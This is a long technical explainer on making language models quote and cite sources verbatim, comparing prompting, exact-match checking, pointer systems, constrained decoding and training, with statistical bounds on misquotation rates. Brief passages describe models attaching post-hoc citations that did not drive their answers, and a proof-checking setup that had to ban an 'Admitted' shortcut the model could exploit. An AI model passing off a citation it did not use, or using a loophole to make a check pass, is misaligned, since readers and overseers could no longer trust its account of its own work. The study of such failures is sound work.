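Most citation prompts contain far fewer demands, so results for short lists are more relevant. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models one to 20 instructions at temperature zero, including requests for citations and named sources. With one instruction, all three models followed it about 96% of the time. With five, they followed 82% to 85% of the instructions. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5 mini 20%. GPT-5 mini had cited every claim in the clinical study, so a model that cites reliably under a short prompt may not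 under a long one.

Measured compliance also depends on how the answers are checked. Kutomanov describes an experiment with ten instructions in which a judge model passed 65.7% of the answers as fully compliant, while a program that tested each instruction passed 21.3%.

### Long documents and long answers

In a long document, a model may fail to find the passage it should cite. Eliav also asked the models about facts in a fictional reference work. Up to about 64,000 tokens, they answered almost perfectly. At the longest length, roughly 370,000 to 510,000 tokens depending on the layout, Sonnet 5's accuracy was between 66.7% and 86.7%. With one layout, three quarters of its failures were statements that it didn't have enough information. In a citation task, the same failure would probably produce a missing citation. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) suggests that long retrieved passages may also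 draw a model's attention away from its instructions.

Models also find it harder to follow instructions in long answers. Kutomanov's review describes a test in which models wrote 16,000-token answers that had to meet particular requirements at particular points. The answers began to depart noticeably from the requirements after about 4,000 tokens, and Qwen2-72B, an older open model, met only 24.0% of the requirements.

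Models seem especially likely to miss requirements that apply at the end of an answer. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested three models, using greedy decoding, on following a formatting rule while doing another task. When the other task was a math problem, compliance with a required ending fell by 17 points in two models and 50 in the third, while compliance with bans on certain words held up well. Each type of rule had only six prompts, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern could help explain uncited closing summaries.

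### Conflicting demands

Some instructions can't be followed together. For example, "be concise" can conflict with "quote in full". In the clinical study, the request for a "short" passage similarly limited the evidence that models quoted.

Anand and Chattaraj tested 231 pairs of instructions and found 15 that were logically impossible to satisfy together, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. Many of the other impossible pairs involved JSON, which can't contain the separate headings that some instructions required. Because the researchers combined instructions at random, impossible pairs account for some of the decline in their results. But about 12% of the pairs that could be satisfied together also failed more often than the results for each instruction alone would predict.

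Requests for named sources tended to work well alongside other instructions. The researchers suggest that a required section, such as a list of assumptions, gives the model a natural place to put citations. In JSON, a developer can provide a separate field for them. A later section covers ways to enforce such formats.

### Does reasoning before the answer help?

A model that reasons before answering can plan its citations and check its draft, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In IFScale, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed nearly all the instructions until there were too many, then got worse quickly. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, got worse with far fewer instructions. *The Instruction Gap* reports that one reasoning model improved on both compliance and accuracy, but another model also did well without the extra reasoning.

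In Mittal's tests, adding five math problems to the prompt lowered the reasoning model o4-mini's compliance from 86.1% to 66.7%. Compliance fell by similar amounts for the other two models.

A model's reasoning can also appear in its answer. When Eliav gave Gemini 3.5 Flash 40 or more rules as prose or in a table, the output often contained the end of what looked like an internal check of the rules, but no essay. A citation program would find nothing usable there.

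Most of these comparisons are between models that differ in much more than reasoning. A better test would be to run one model on the same citation task with reasoning on and off.

### Which changes to the prompt help?

Stating the required standard explicitly has some of the best evidence behind it. In the clinical study, results improved when the instruction asked for complete support. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested a similar change on models that check legal citations. The new prompt told them to look for the quoted words on the cited page and not to accept a page just because it covered the same topic. It also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. On hard cases, recall (the share of target cases the models caught) rose by 9.7 to 27.8 points on one set of documents and by 6.5 to 35.5 points on another. The researchers made these changes together, so the results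 don't show how much the example contributed. Checking a citation is also a different task from writing one.

Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt can also help. In one test in Kutomanov's review, users added requirements over a conversation of up to 20 turns, and listing them all again at the end raised compliance by an average of 22.3 points. Mittal reports that a prominent instruction and a closing reminder raised compliance to 90–100%. However, those prompts also contained only one of the two original tasks, so the lighter workload may explain part of the gain.

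Rewriting a long list of instructions helps weaker models most. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group related instructions, merge duplicates and mark which should take priority in a conflict. For lists of 8 to 20 instructions, the rewritten lists raised GPT-5 mini's compliance by 11.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3, but made no reliable difference to Sonnet 4.6's.

Examples can show a model the right format, but it may copy their content too. When Chen and Ou put a sample sentence in their prompt for generating practice interviews, GPT-5.4 used it in more than 25 of the 60. In a later comparison, GPT-5.4 produced the required format every time, whether the prompt included five examples or none. A prompt for citations should therefore use an example that couldn't be mistaken for a quotation from the real source.

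People often recommend extracting quotations before writing the answer, but it is less clear what effect this step has by itself. *VeriCite* combines extraction with a check of each passage and a final rewrite, so an improvement in the whole system wouldn't show what extraction adds. Extraction does let a program check the quotations before the model uses them in an answer.

The layout and position of the instructions have no consistent effect on compliance. Eliav found that organizing rules with headings and bullet points did not reliably help. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Haiku 4.5's compliance by 6.6 points, lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7 and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5's.

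## Why can rule-based software be checked in ways a language model cannot?

A better prompt can make exact quotations more likely, but some developers need to know that every quotation will be exact. They can sometimes confirm this for a short conventional program by reading its code, but they have to test a language model on examples and estimate how often it fails.

### A function that can only return the source's words

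This function, written in the programming language Python, returns the characters from position i to position j of a source:

```python
def quote(source, i, j):
    if not 1 <= i <= j <= len(source):
        raise ValueError("No such passage")
    return source[i-1:j]
```

The second line checks that both positions exist and are in the right order. If they aren't, the third line stops the function with an error message. Otherwise, the last line returns the passage, using i-1 because Python counts characters from zero. With Guideline A as the source, quote(source, 1, 57) returns "Patients with this condition should not receive the drug."

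As long as the source is a text and i and j are whole numbers, the function either returns one continuous stretch of the source or stops without returning any text. Any text it returns is verbatim, because no line of the code can add, change or skip a character.

This argument doesn't depend on what the source contains, so it holds equally for a misprint, a password or a row of 300 identical letters. It also means nobody has to test every valid pair of positions. Guideline A, with 109 characters, has 5,995 such pairs, and a document of 100,000 characters has about five billion.

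The guarantee covers only the wording. A person or another program still has to choose positions that don't cut off something important, such as "over two weeks".

### Why reading a model's code doesn't settle the question

A language model also runs on ordinary code, which anyone can read if the model is openly available. This code consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add numbers. Whether the output matches the source depends on the model's billions of parameters. Fine-tuning made Qwen3-4B far better at copying contract clauses by changing its parameters. The steps of the calculation stayed the same, so reading the code wouldn't reveal which version copies well.

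To prove that a model always quotes exactly under greedy decoding, someone would have to show that the source margin is positive at every token of every quotation, for any source and instruction. They would also have to show that the model starts and stops each quotation in the right place. Testing every case is impossible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 contexts of just 100 tokens. Nobody has found an argument that covers every case at once, as the argument for the function does.

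Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can copy repetitive strings. Their proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 or any other trained model has them.

### Finding and fixing a fault

If the programmer forgets the "-1" in the last line of the function, a request for characters 1 to 57 returns "atients with this condition should not receive the drug." The programmer can trace the missing "P" to that line, add the "-1" and rerun the test. Every valid request goes through that line, so the correction fixes them all.

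*CASPER* (2026), a paper on testing systems built on language models, notes that in traditional software, one failed test is enough to show that a change has broken something. For language models, it favors judging groups of related cases, partly because their output varies and is sensitive to the prompt.

If a model writes "stop after two weeks", no line of code contains the mistake. The developer can revise the prompt, but this may make other answers wrong. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise the prompts that GPT-4o mini used to answer multiple-choice questions at temperature zero. On 393 test questions, the new prompts corrected 31 answers but made 23 correct ones wrong, a net gain of only eight. Some of these changes may have come from run-to-run variation.

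A revised prompt can also work better on the examples used to develop it than on new ones. On a legal task, the prompt that Mitra and Mahmud's system chose raised GPT-4o mini's score by 12 points on the questions used to choose the prompt, but lowered it by two points on unseen questions. A developer who improves a citation prompt by trial and error therefore needs fresh documents for the final test.

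Replacing the model can change even more. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave the same prompts to successive versions of several models, which rated the relevance of search results from 0 to 3. With one prompt, 28.0% of the ratings went from right to wrong when GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini. The paper describes this as a share of the previously correct ratings, but its accuracy figures are possible only if it is a share of all ratings, which would mean that GPT-5 mini got wrong nearly half of the ratings that GPT-4o mini had got right. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash, only 2.3% went from right to wrong.

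An update that improves a model overall can still make some correct answers wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied updates to small open models and found no single measurement that reliably predicted which answers would become wrong. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

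These experiments show why an error rate measured before a change may not apply afterward, although none of them tested quotations. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) treats any change to the model, the prompt or the temperature as creating a new system to test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests after a change to the model or prompt, or a major update to the documents.

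Developers don't always know when a model has changed. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) therefore suggests using a pinned version, which the provider keeps fixed, where one is available. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have changed its systems without announcing it, although random sampling could have had the same effect.

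### What 300 perfect quotations show

Suppose a developer tests a model on 300 quotations and finds no errors. If every quotation has the same chance, p, of containing an error, independently of the others, the chance of this result is

> (1 − p)^300

A model that misquotes 1% of the time would pass the test about 4.9% of the time.

The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a perfect result has a 5% chance of happening. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. For n trials, it is

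> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 quotations, the bound is 0.99%. The true error rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean almost 100 misquotations in 10,000.

| Quotations tested, all perfect | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors this would allow in 10,000 quotations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
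| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many perfect quotations. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

In the clinical study's best result, Gemini 3.8 Flash copied all 682 of its quotations exactly. The same formula gives an upper bound of 0.44% on its error rate, or about 44 errors in 10,000 quotations. This bound is slightly optimistic because the formula assumes that the quotations are independent, but many came from the same answers or guideline sections.

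Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes a standard correction for related samples. If the samples come in groups of m, the effective sample size is

> n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose the 300 quotations came from 30 answers with ten quotations each, and ρ is 0.1. They would then count as only about 158 independent quotations, and the upper bound would be about 1.9%. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula gives only an approximation.

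### Why the bound may not apply to other documents

The bound holds only for inputs like those in the test. Kaur points out that a perfect result on one set of inputs does not limit the error rate on another, unless there is reason to think the two sets are alike. In the copying tests at temperature zero, DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied random keys almost perfectly, but an error rate estimated from those results would have been badly wrong for contracts.

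Errors can also cluster on a few unusual inputs, which a small sample may miss. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, gave three small models thousands of versions of the same math problems with different names and numbers. One problem asked how many of a juggler's golf balls were blue. In 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on it, 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In one such failure, the model calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Other fractions rarely caused errors, so a test that left out 2/7 would have made the model look much more reliable than it was.

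Kim and colleagues used this clustering to test with fewer model runs. Their method finds the kinds of input that cause failures, tests them more often, and adjusts the result for how common those inputs are. Random testing needed up to 156 times as many runs for the same precision. A developer could test quotations in a similar way by including extra documents with misprints or near-duplicate clauses. Without the adjustment, the error rate would reflect the extra difficult documents rather than ordinary use.

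### How a test decides whether an answer is right

A test needs a way to decide whether the output is correct. Software testers call this the test oracle, and the difficulty of finding a good one the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research, notes that a test is only as good as its oracle.

The oracle for exact wording is simple, because a program can search the source for the quotation. It is much harder to decide whether the quotation supports the claim, and even the models acting as judges in the clinical study disagreed about this. A tester can't avoid the problem by writing out one expected answer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that the same request can have several acceptable answers. With Guideline A, for example, a model could quote both sentences together or attach each one to a separate claim.

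Because a model's output can vary, Dobslaw and colleagues recommend running the same test several times and combining the results. They suggest that a strict format rule should count as broken if any run breaks it, while a request for politeness might only need to be met in most runs. Exact quotation should be treated like the format rule. Even so, a model that misquotes a particular passage 10% of the time has a 59% chance of quoting it correctly five times in a row.

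It is also hard to know when a language model has been tested enough. For conventional programs, developers often measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. One valid request and one invalid request can run every line of the quotation function. But a language model runs much the same code for every request, so testing one quotation could give nearly full coverage without showing how the model will handle the next. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted way to measure whether an AI agent has been tested sufficiently.

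### Large programs are hard to verify too

The quotation function is very easy to prove correct, but proving a larger program correct is hard. One example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer). According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, the original proof took 200,000 lines to cover 7,500 lines of code. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. Donaldson (2026) reports in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that reverifying the kernel after developers added one feature took about another person-year. Faults may still remain in parts the proof doesn't cover, such as the code that starts the kernel.

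Most software has no such proof, so its developers rely on testing. Donaldson quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can be used to reveal bugs "but never to show their absence". A large document-search product could therefore need the same kind of sampling as a language model, even if it contained no AI.

In rule-based software, a programmer can put the copying step in a small, separate function. Faults elsewhere in the program can then affect a quotation only by giving that function the wrong source or positions, or by altering the text afterward. A programmer can look for such alterations in the code that handles the result. When a language model writes out a quotation, the same calculation composes the answer and copies the text, so there is no small part to verify separately.

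### Faulty source text

The function's guarantee applies to the text it receives, which may differ from the page the reader sees. Many PDF files store characters by their position on the page, so a program that extracts the text has to work out the reading order. It may mix up two columns, put a footnote in the middle of a sentence or lose a superscript. The function would then copy the mistake exactly. If a vision-language model reads the page instead, it may "correct" words before the function receives them.

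A language model that quotes from the extracted text can repeat extraction errors and add its own. Extraction errors are also easier to fix than the model's, because someone can compare the extracted text with the original once and correct it. Every later quotation the function takes from that passage will then be right.

### A deterministic model would still be opaque

Huo and colleagues cite determinism as one way traditional software differs from language models. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, a developer can reproduce a misquotation and confirm that a new prompt fixes it. But that test shows only that the prompt works for that request. The next document could still contain a word that the model always gets wrong.

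A random program can also come with a guarantee. If the quotation function picked i and j at random from the valid positions, nobody could predict which passage it would return, but the passage would always be verbatim, for the same reason as before. The function can be checked because a short argument covers all its possible outputs, and making a language model deterministic doesn't provide such an argument.

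### Why a finished quotation is easy to check

Predicting whether a model will quote correctly means reasoning about billions of parameters and an enormous number of possible inputs. Checking a quotation that it has already written requires only the quotation and the source. In Python, the check takes one short expression:

```python
quotation in source
```

The check returns true only if the quotation matches a continuous stretch of the source character for character. The model, prompt and temperature don't affect the result. A system that shows only quotations passing this check will never show a reworded one.

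The check can't make the model produce a quotation that passes. In the clinical study, a strict search would have rejected more than half of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations. A developer still has to sample the system's output to estimate how often it will have no quotation to show, but doesn't need to sample to establish that the quotations it does show are verbatim.

Mathematical proof shows the same difference. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write proofs for Iris, a framework for showing that complex programs behave correctly. An ordinary program, the proof checker, tested each attempt, and the model had up to 30 tries at each proof. It proved all 4,257 results in the core of Iris. Nobody could have guaranteed this in advance, but relying on the accepted proofs doesn't require trusting the model. It may have seen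 some of the published human proofs during training, which would make its success less impressive but wouldn't affect whether its proofs are valid.

This work may also make conventional software easier to verify. Much of the effort in a project like seL4 goes into writing the proof, and Donaldson expects AI to make it practical to take on projects that few people would have attempted before.

However, a check catches only the errors its rule covers. The proof system has a command, "Admitted", that accepts a result without proving it, so Kan and colleagues had to ban that command. They also had to check that the model hadn't dropped or altered the results it was supposed to prove. The search for a quotation has similar loopholes, since it accepts misleading fragments and, in Python, even an empty quotation.

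## How can quoted wording be checked or guaranteed?

There are three ways a developer can ensure that readers see only exact quotations. Software can check each quotation against the source and hold back any that don't match. The model can instead identify a passage for software to copy. The program that runs the model can also block every token that would depart from the source, which is called constrained decoding. Developers can also train a model to quote more, but training doesn't guarantee that any particular quotation will be exact.

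| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search after generation | Every quotation shown is in the source | Some claims lose their quotation or need another attempt | A misleading fragment passes |
| Pointer | Every quotation shown is in the source | Someone has to split and label the source | The model gives the number of an irrelevant sentence |
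| Constrained decoding | Every quotation generated is in the source | The developer needs control over each token | The model stops too early or starts in the wrong place |
| Training | Nothing about any single quotation | A training run | Any of the deviations described earlier |

With every method, the model may claim more than the quotation supports. It may also leave out the citation unless the developer adds a separate rule requiring one.

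### Searching for the quotation

A strict search rejects quotations with harmless formatting differences, so a practical checker works in stages. The first three stages below follow the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues.

1. Search for the exact string in the section that the citation names.
2. If that fails, standardize the formatting of both texts and search again. The clinical checker puts everything in lower case, replaces curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, and reduces each run of spaces to one. It also strips out the guideline's reference numbers, bullets and table markup.
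3. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, split it there and look for the pieces in the source, in the same order.
4. If the quotation still fails, ask the model again, show the claim with a warning, or remove the quotation.

The second stage should ignore only differences that don't affect the meaning. A program that deletes all punctuation will match "1.5 mg" with "15 mg". NFKC, a common way of standardizing characters, turns 10⁶ into 106. It is safest to use the standardized text only to find the passage, then show the reader the original characters from the source.

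The third stage accepts altered quotations most easily. The clinical checker ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, as long as at least two longer ones remain. It would accept "Patients with this condition should … always … receive the drug" as a quotation from Guideline A, even though the source says "should not" and doesn't contain "always". Checking every piece would catch the added "always" but not the skipped "not". Since the program locates each piece in the source, it could show the reader the skipped words, or reject any gap that contains "not", "unless" or "except". Such checks matter most for a model like GPT-4.1 mini, which relied on an ellipsis for 7.3% of its quotations, the highest share in the study.

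Asking again works well if the error was random. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10 chance of failing, the chance that the first attempt and three retries all fail is 1 in 10,000. If the model keeps repeating the error, pointing it out and supplying the passage again may help, because this changes the context.

Retries also favor short quotations, since a three-word fragment is easier to copy than a full sentence. A minimum length limits this effect and rules out empty quotations. Yeginbergen and colleagues required at least 20 characters in their study of three citation methods.

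If the retries fail, the program should mark the claim as unverified. If it silently removed the quotation instead, readers couldn't tell that a check had failed. With a model such as Claude Haiku 4.5, readers would see many of these warnings.

### Why a 93% match can reverse the meaning

Some programs accept a quotation that nearly matches the source. A common measure is the number of characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The table applies this measure to Guideline A, with a threshold of 90%.

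| Change to the quotation | Edits | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not " deleted from the first sentence | 4 in 57 characters | 93% | Accepted |
| "over two weeks" becomes "after two weeks" | 3 in 51 characters | 94% | Accepted |
| "condition" becomes "illness" | 9 in 57 characters | 84% | Rejected |

The program accepts the two dangerous changes and rejects the fairly harmless one because it compares letters rather than meaning. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, because deleting "not " from a 400-character quotation still leaves a similarity of 99%.

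Approximate matching is much safer for finding the passage the model was trying to quote. In one method that Yeginbergen and colleagues tested, the model writes a quotation and software replaces it with the most similar passage in the cited document. They measured similarity by dividing the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number that appear in either (Jaccard similarity), and required a score of at least 0.7. If the model dropped "not" from the first sentence of Guideline A, its quotation would score 8/9, or 0.89, so the software would restore the original sentence. The claim beside it might still recommend the drug, but the reader could see the contradiction.

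In one example from the study, the model quoted the source's phrase "culturally responsible learning environments" but replaced "responsible" with "responsive", the word used in a nearby heading. The software restored "responsible". That word may be a misprint in the source, but an exact quotation should keep it.

The most similar passage isn't always the right one. The invented contract from earlier gives the Supplier thirty days to report a breach and the Customer sixty. If the model writes "The Customer shall give notice of any breach within thirty days", its sentence shares ten words with each clause and scores 0.83 against both. The program can't determine whether the model got the party or the deadline wrong, so it should report the tie instead of choosing a clause.

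### Letting software supply the words

In a pointer system, software usually splits the source into numbered sentences, and the model writes the numbers instead of copying the sentences. With Guideline A, the model could write "Patients with this condition should stop the drug over two weeks [1–2]", and the software would print both sentences. Misprints and unusual names stay unchanged, as with the extraction function in the previous section.

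*VeriTrail* (2025) describes a system that uses this method to look for unsupported claims in AI-generated text. A model reads the numbered source sentences and returns the numbers of those that strongly suggest a claim is true or false. Software discards any number that doesn't match a sentence and fetches the sentences for the rest, so the system can't invent evidence. The model also summarizes the sentences it selected, but the guarantee doesn't cover that summary.

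A model can also learn to give pointers to its sources as it writes. *LongCite* (2024) describes two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, trained to answer questions about long documents and cite individual sentences. The training also reduced unsupported statements and made the models draw more evenly on the whole document, but it doesn't ensure that they cite the right sentence every time.

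Anthropic added a pointer system called Citations to its API in January 2025. The developer supplies the documents and turns the feature on. Anthropic's software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, Claude cites one or more of them in an internal format, and the software converts each citation into the quoted text and its location. Willison connects Citations with Deterministic Quoting, an earlier design by Matt Yeung in which software copies the quotations from the source so that the model can't alter them. Willison liked Yeung's idea but noted that it took complex code to build.

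The location depends on the type of document. For plain text, it is a range of characters counted from zero, and the end number is the position of the first character after the quotation. In Anthropic's example, "The grass is green." runs from 0 to 20 because the range includes the space before the next sentence. The first sentence of Guideline A would likewise run from 0 to 58. Counting from one and leaving out the space would give 1 to 57, and a developer who confuses the two systems could cut off the first letter. For PDFs, the location is only a page number, but the reader still gets the quoted text. Claude can't cite images or scanned pages that contain no extractable text.

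In its May 2026 documentation, Anthropic guaranteed that every citation contains a valid pointer to the supplied documents, though a valid pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence. Anthropic also reported, without giving figures, that Claude was significantly more likely to cite the most relevant passages with the citations feature than when prompted for quotations.

The feature slightly increases the number of input tokens because it adds instructions and splits up the documents. But Anthropic doesn't charge for the quoted text as output, so a developer who needs long quotations may pay less than if Claude wrote them out.

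Citing whole sentences prevents the cut that turns "should stop over two weeks" into "should stop", but the model can still cite the second sentence of Guideline A alone, without the text that explains who "those" are. Software can also split a sentence in the wrong place, for example after "approx." in a dose. Anthropic lets developers define their own units, so a developer could keep a table row together with its column headings.

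A pointer system also removes the copied words, which can help correct a wrong line number. In the veterinary study, Mistral Small 4 sometimes copied an excerpt exactly but gave the wrong line numbers, and software could use the excerpt to find the correct lines. If the model had written only the numbers, the reader would have seen the wrong text. A developer could ask for both the sentence number and the sentence's first few words, then flag any citation where the two don't match.

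Some systems return only passages copied from the source. *ACL-Verbatim* applies one of these, VerbatimRAG, to research papers on language technology. In its most accurate version, a small model with 150 million parameters can't reword the source because it only labels each token of the retrieved text as relevant or not. The system then returns the relevant stretches.

The system can still select the wrong text. The researchers compared the words it selected with those that human experts had marked as relevant, using the F1 score, which is 100 only if the system selects all the relevant words and no others. The small model scored 53.6, and the best of the language models they tested scored 48.7. The paper's title refers to "hallucination-free" question answering, which is fair if it means that the system doesn't invent text. But a reader could still get an irrelevant passage or miss an important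 exception.

### Blocking tokens that aren't in the source

The best-known early system to use constrained decoding for quotations is GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from the AI company DeepMind. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe how it answers questions from web pages found through Google Search. It writes the claim, the title of the source and the quotation in a fixed format. An answer based on Guideline A would look like this:

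```
%<Stop the drug over two weeks.>%(Guideline A)%[Those already taking it should stop over two weeks.]%
```

The symbols determine which rule the program applies. In the claim, the model can write any token. In the round brackets, it must copy the title of a supplied document. In the square brackets, it can only begin a stretch of source text, continue it or close the quotation. The program enforces these rules by blocking the logits of any token the current rule doesn't allow.

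Suppose the model has just written "Those already taking it should stop" and would normally choose the wrong word, "after". The program blocks "after" because the source doesn't continue that way. But the model can still close the quotation, so blocking one error may cause another:

| Next token | Probability before blocking | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| "after" | 60% | 0% |
| End of quotation | 30% | 75% |
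| "over" | 10% | 25% |

With greedy decoding, the model now ends the quotation before "over two weeks". The shortened quotation is still verbatim, so an exact search would accept it. The simple margin corrections that researchers compared with CopyGen also failed to solve the problem of where a copy should end.

The program has to track the whole quotation, not just the last word. If it checked only pairs of adjacent words, it would allow the spliced quotation "Those already taking it should not receive the drug".

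Constrained decoding guarantees exact quotations only if the code is correct. Menick and colleagues called their implementation a prototype. When they later trained the model by reinforcement learning, they still had to penalize answers with a malformed, inexact or empty quotation, or the wrong title. The method also requires control over token choices. Developers have that control when they run an open model themselves, but usually not when they use a commercial service.

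Quoting a source exactly did not ensure that the quotation was good evidence. Menick and colleagues asked people whether each answer was a reasonable reply and whether its quotation was enough to confirm the answer. The answers were to 121 questions from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations.

| System | Answers that met both standards |
|---|---|
| Prompted model with constrained quotations | 20.7% |
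| Prompted model, with software attaching the most similar source sentences | 42.1% |
| Model after reinforcement learning, first answer | 46.3% |
| Model after reinforcement learning, best-rated of 16 answers | 66.9% |

The first two systems both used a model with no special training for the task. In the second, the model wrote only the claim, and software then chose the evidence. This doubled the success rate, but it isn't a clean test of constrained decoding, because the software supplied two more sentences of evidence than the answer contained and could choose among several attempts. The last row shows the value of selection. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored the 16 answers, and the system returned the highest-scoring one.

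A claim can be false even when a quotation fully supports it. GopherCite did no better than earlier systems on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common false beliefs. Menick and colleagues explain that their test of support doesn't distinguish what a document states from what is true. For example, a quotation from a novel can fully support a claim about an event that never happened.

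### Training a model to quote

Training can make exact quotation more common. After brief training on good examples, the largest GopherCite model copied about 75% of its quotations perfectly without the constraint. The rest needed the constraint or a later check.

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, introduced Quote-Tuning, which trains a model to quote more. They had a small Llama 2 model write several answers to each question and measured what share of the 25-character runs in each answer appeared in Wikipedia. They then used preference training to favor answers with a higher share. On questions from Google users, the average share rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. Picking the best of 32 answers from the original model reached 50.4%, but required much more computation per answer.

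Quote-Tuning doesn't guarantee that any passage is exact, and almost half of the runs still had no match. It teaches the model to repeat text it remembers from training, so the results don't show whether the model would copy a supplied document more accurately.

### A comparison of three methods

Yeginbergen and colleagues compared three methods on the same questions. The first relied on the instruction alone, the second replaced each quotation with the most similar source passage, and the third used constrained decoding. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions about general knowledge (ASQA), biomedicine (BioASQ) and 32 professional fields (ExpertQA).

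The table shows how closely the quotations matched the evidence marked as correct, again using F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Questions and model | Instruction alone | Most similar passage | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Qwen | 12.80 | 61.87 | 55.11 |
| ASQA, Gemma | 12.42 | 41.80 | 29.99 |
| BioASQ, Qwen | 6.18 | 24.23 | 17.35 |
| BioASQ, Gemma | 28.84 | 20.90 | 20.76 |
| ExpertQA, Qwen | 5.56 | 28.44 | 27.23 |
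| ExpertQA, Gemma | 16.01 | 30.13 | 27.34 |

Both ways of enforcing the wording usually improved the choice of evidence as well, but Gemma did worse with them on the biomedical questions. Even the best score was far below 100. For ASQA and ExpertQA, GPT-5.4 mini marked the correct evidence and the researchers then reviewed its choices, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model.

The stricter methods also led to more refusals. On ASQA, the system refused to answer 56.6% of questions with constrained decoding and 41.7% with the most similar passage, compared with 0.2% with the instruction alone. Some refusals were probably right, because the documents didn't always contain explicit evidence. Others may have resulted from the way the system retried after a failure. Each retry raised the temperature by 0.5, so a third would run at 2.2, which makes exact copying harder.

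The researchers' description suggests that their constrained system restarts when the model generates a wrong word. GopherCite instead blocks the wrong word, and the model continues with an allowed one. Constrained decoding may therefore not always produce such a high refusal rate.

### Requiring a citation for every claim

A constraint can also enforce the format of an answer. Yeginbergen and colleagues' constrained system required a document label and a quotation after every claim. On yes-or-no questions in BioASQ, the share of answers with a citation rose from 35.6% with the instruction alone to 90.4% with the constraint, but the accuracy score fell from 81.77 to 63.88. The researchers attribute the instruction-only system's higher score to answers that gave no evidence, and they don't regard answering without evidence as a success. A user who only wanted the right answer would still see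 the drop as a disadvantage.

Many commercial services offer a form of constrained decoding called structured outputs. The developer describes the fields an answer must contain, and the service ensures that the output fits. A developer could require a sentence number with each claim and allow only numbers that exist. The model could still choose the wrong number, or make a claim in a field that doesn't require a number, such as a closing summary.

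In May 2026, Anthropic's service returned an error if a developer turned on both Citations and structured outputs, because Citations has to insert citations between stretches of ordinary text. Anthropic now suggests asking Claude for one line per field, with a citation on each line, and converting the answer to structured data afterward. It warns that a prompt asking only for JSON may produce few or no citations. It also tells developers to check every field, because the service doesn't guarantee that a field will have a value or a citation.

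A program can count missing citations, but checking whether a quotation supports its claim still takes a person or a second model.

### Did the model use the passage it cited?

A citation can support a claim without being the reason the model made it. Suppose a model has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany and also receives a document containing that fact. It could take the answer from the document, or answer from memory and then look for a document that supports the answer. The answer and citation would look the same in both cases.

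In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the model's claim, and faithful if the document also influenced that claim. They use the term post-rationalization for when a model answers from memory and then adds a matching citation.

Someone checking a single fact may need only a correct citation. Faithfulness, meaning that the model's answer is actually based on the source it cites, matters more when a document changes. After a hospital updates its guideline, a model that answers from memory could keep giving the old advice, and exact quotation doesn't prevent this. GopherCite, for example, writes its claim before its quotation, and Menick and colleagues note that the quotation may not reflect why the model made the claim.

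Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model designed to answer from supplied documents. After it answered a question, they added a short phrase from its answer to a document it hadn't cited for that phrase, then asked the question again. In one case, they added the name "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited the Nixon passage, along with two others, as a source for who played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films.

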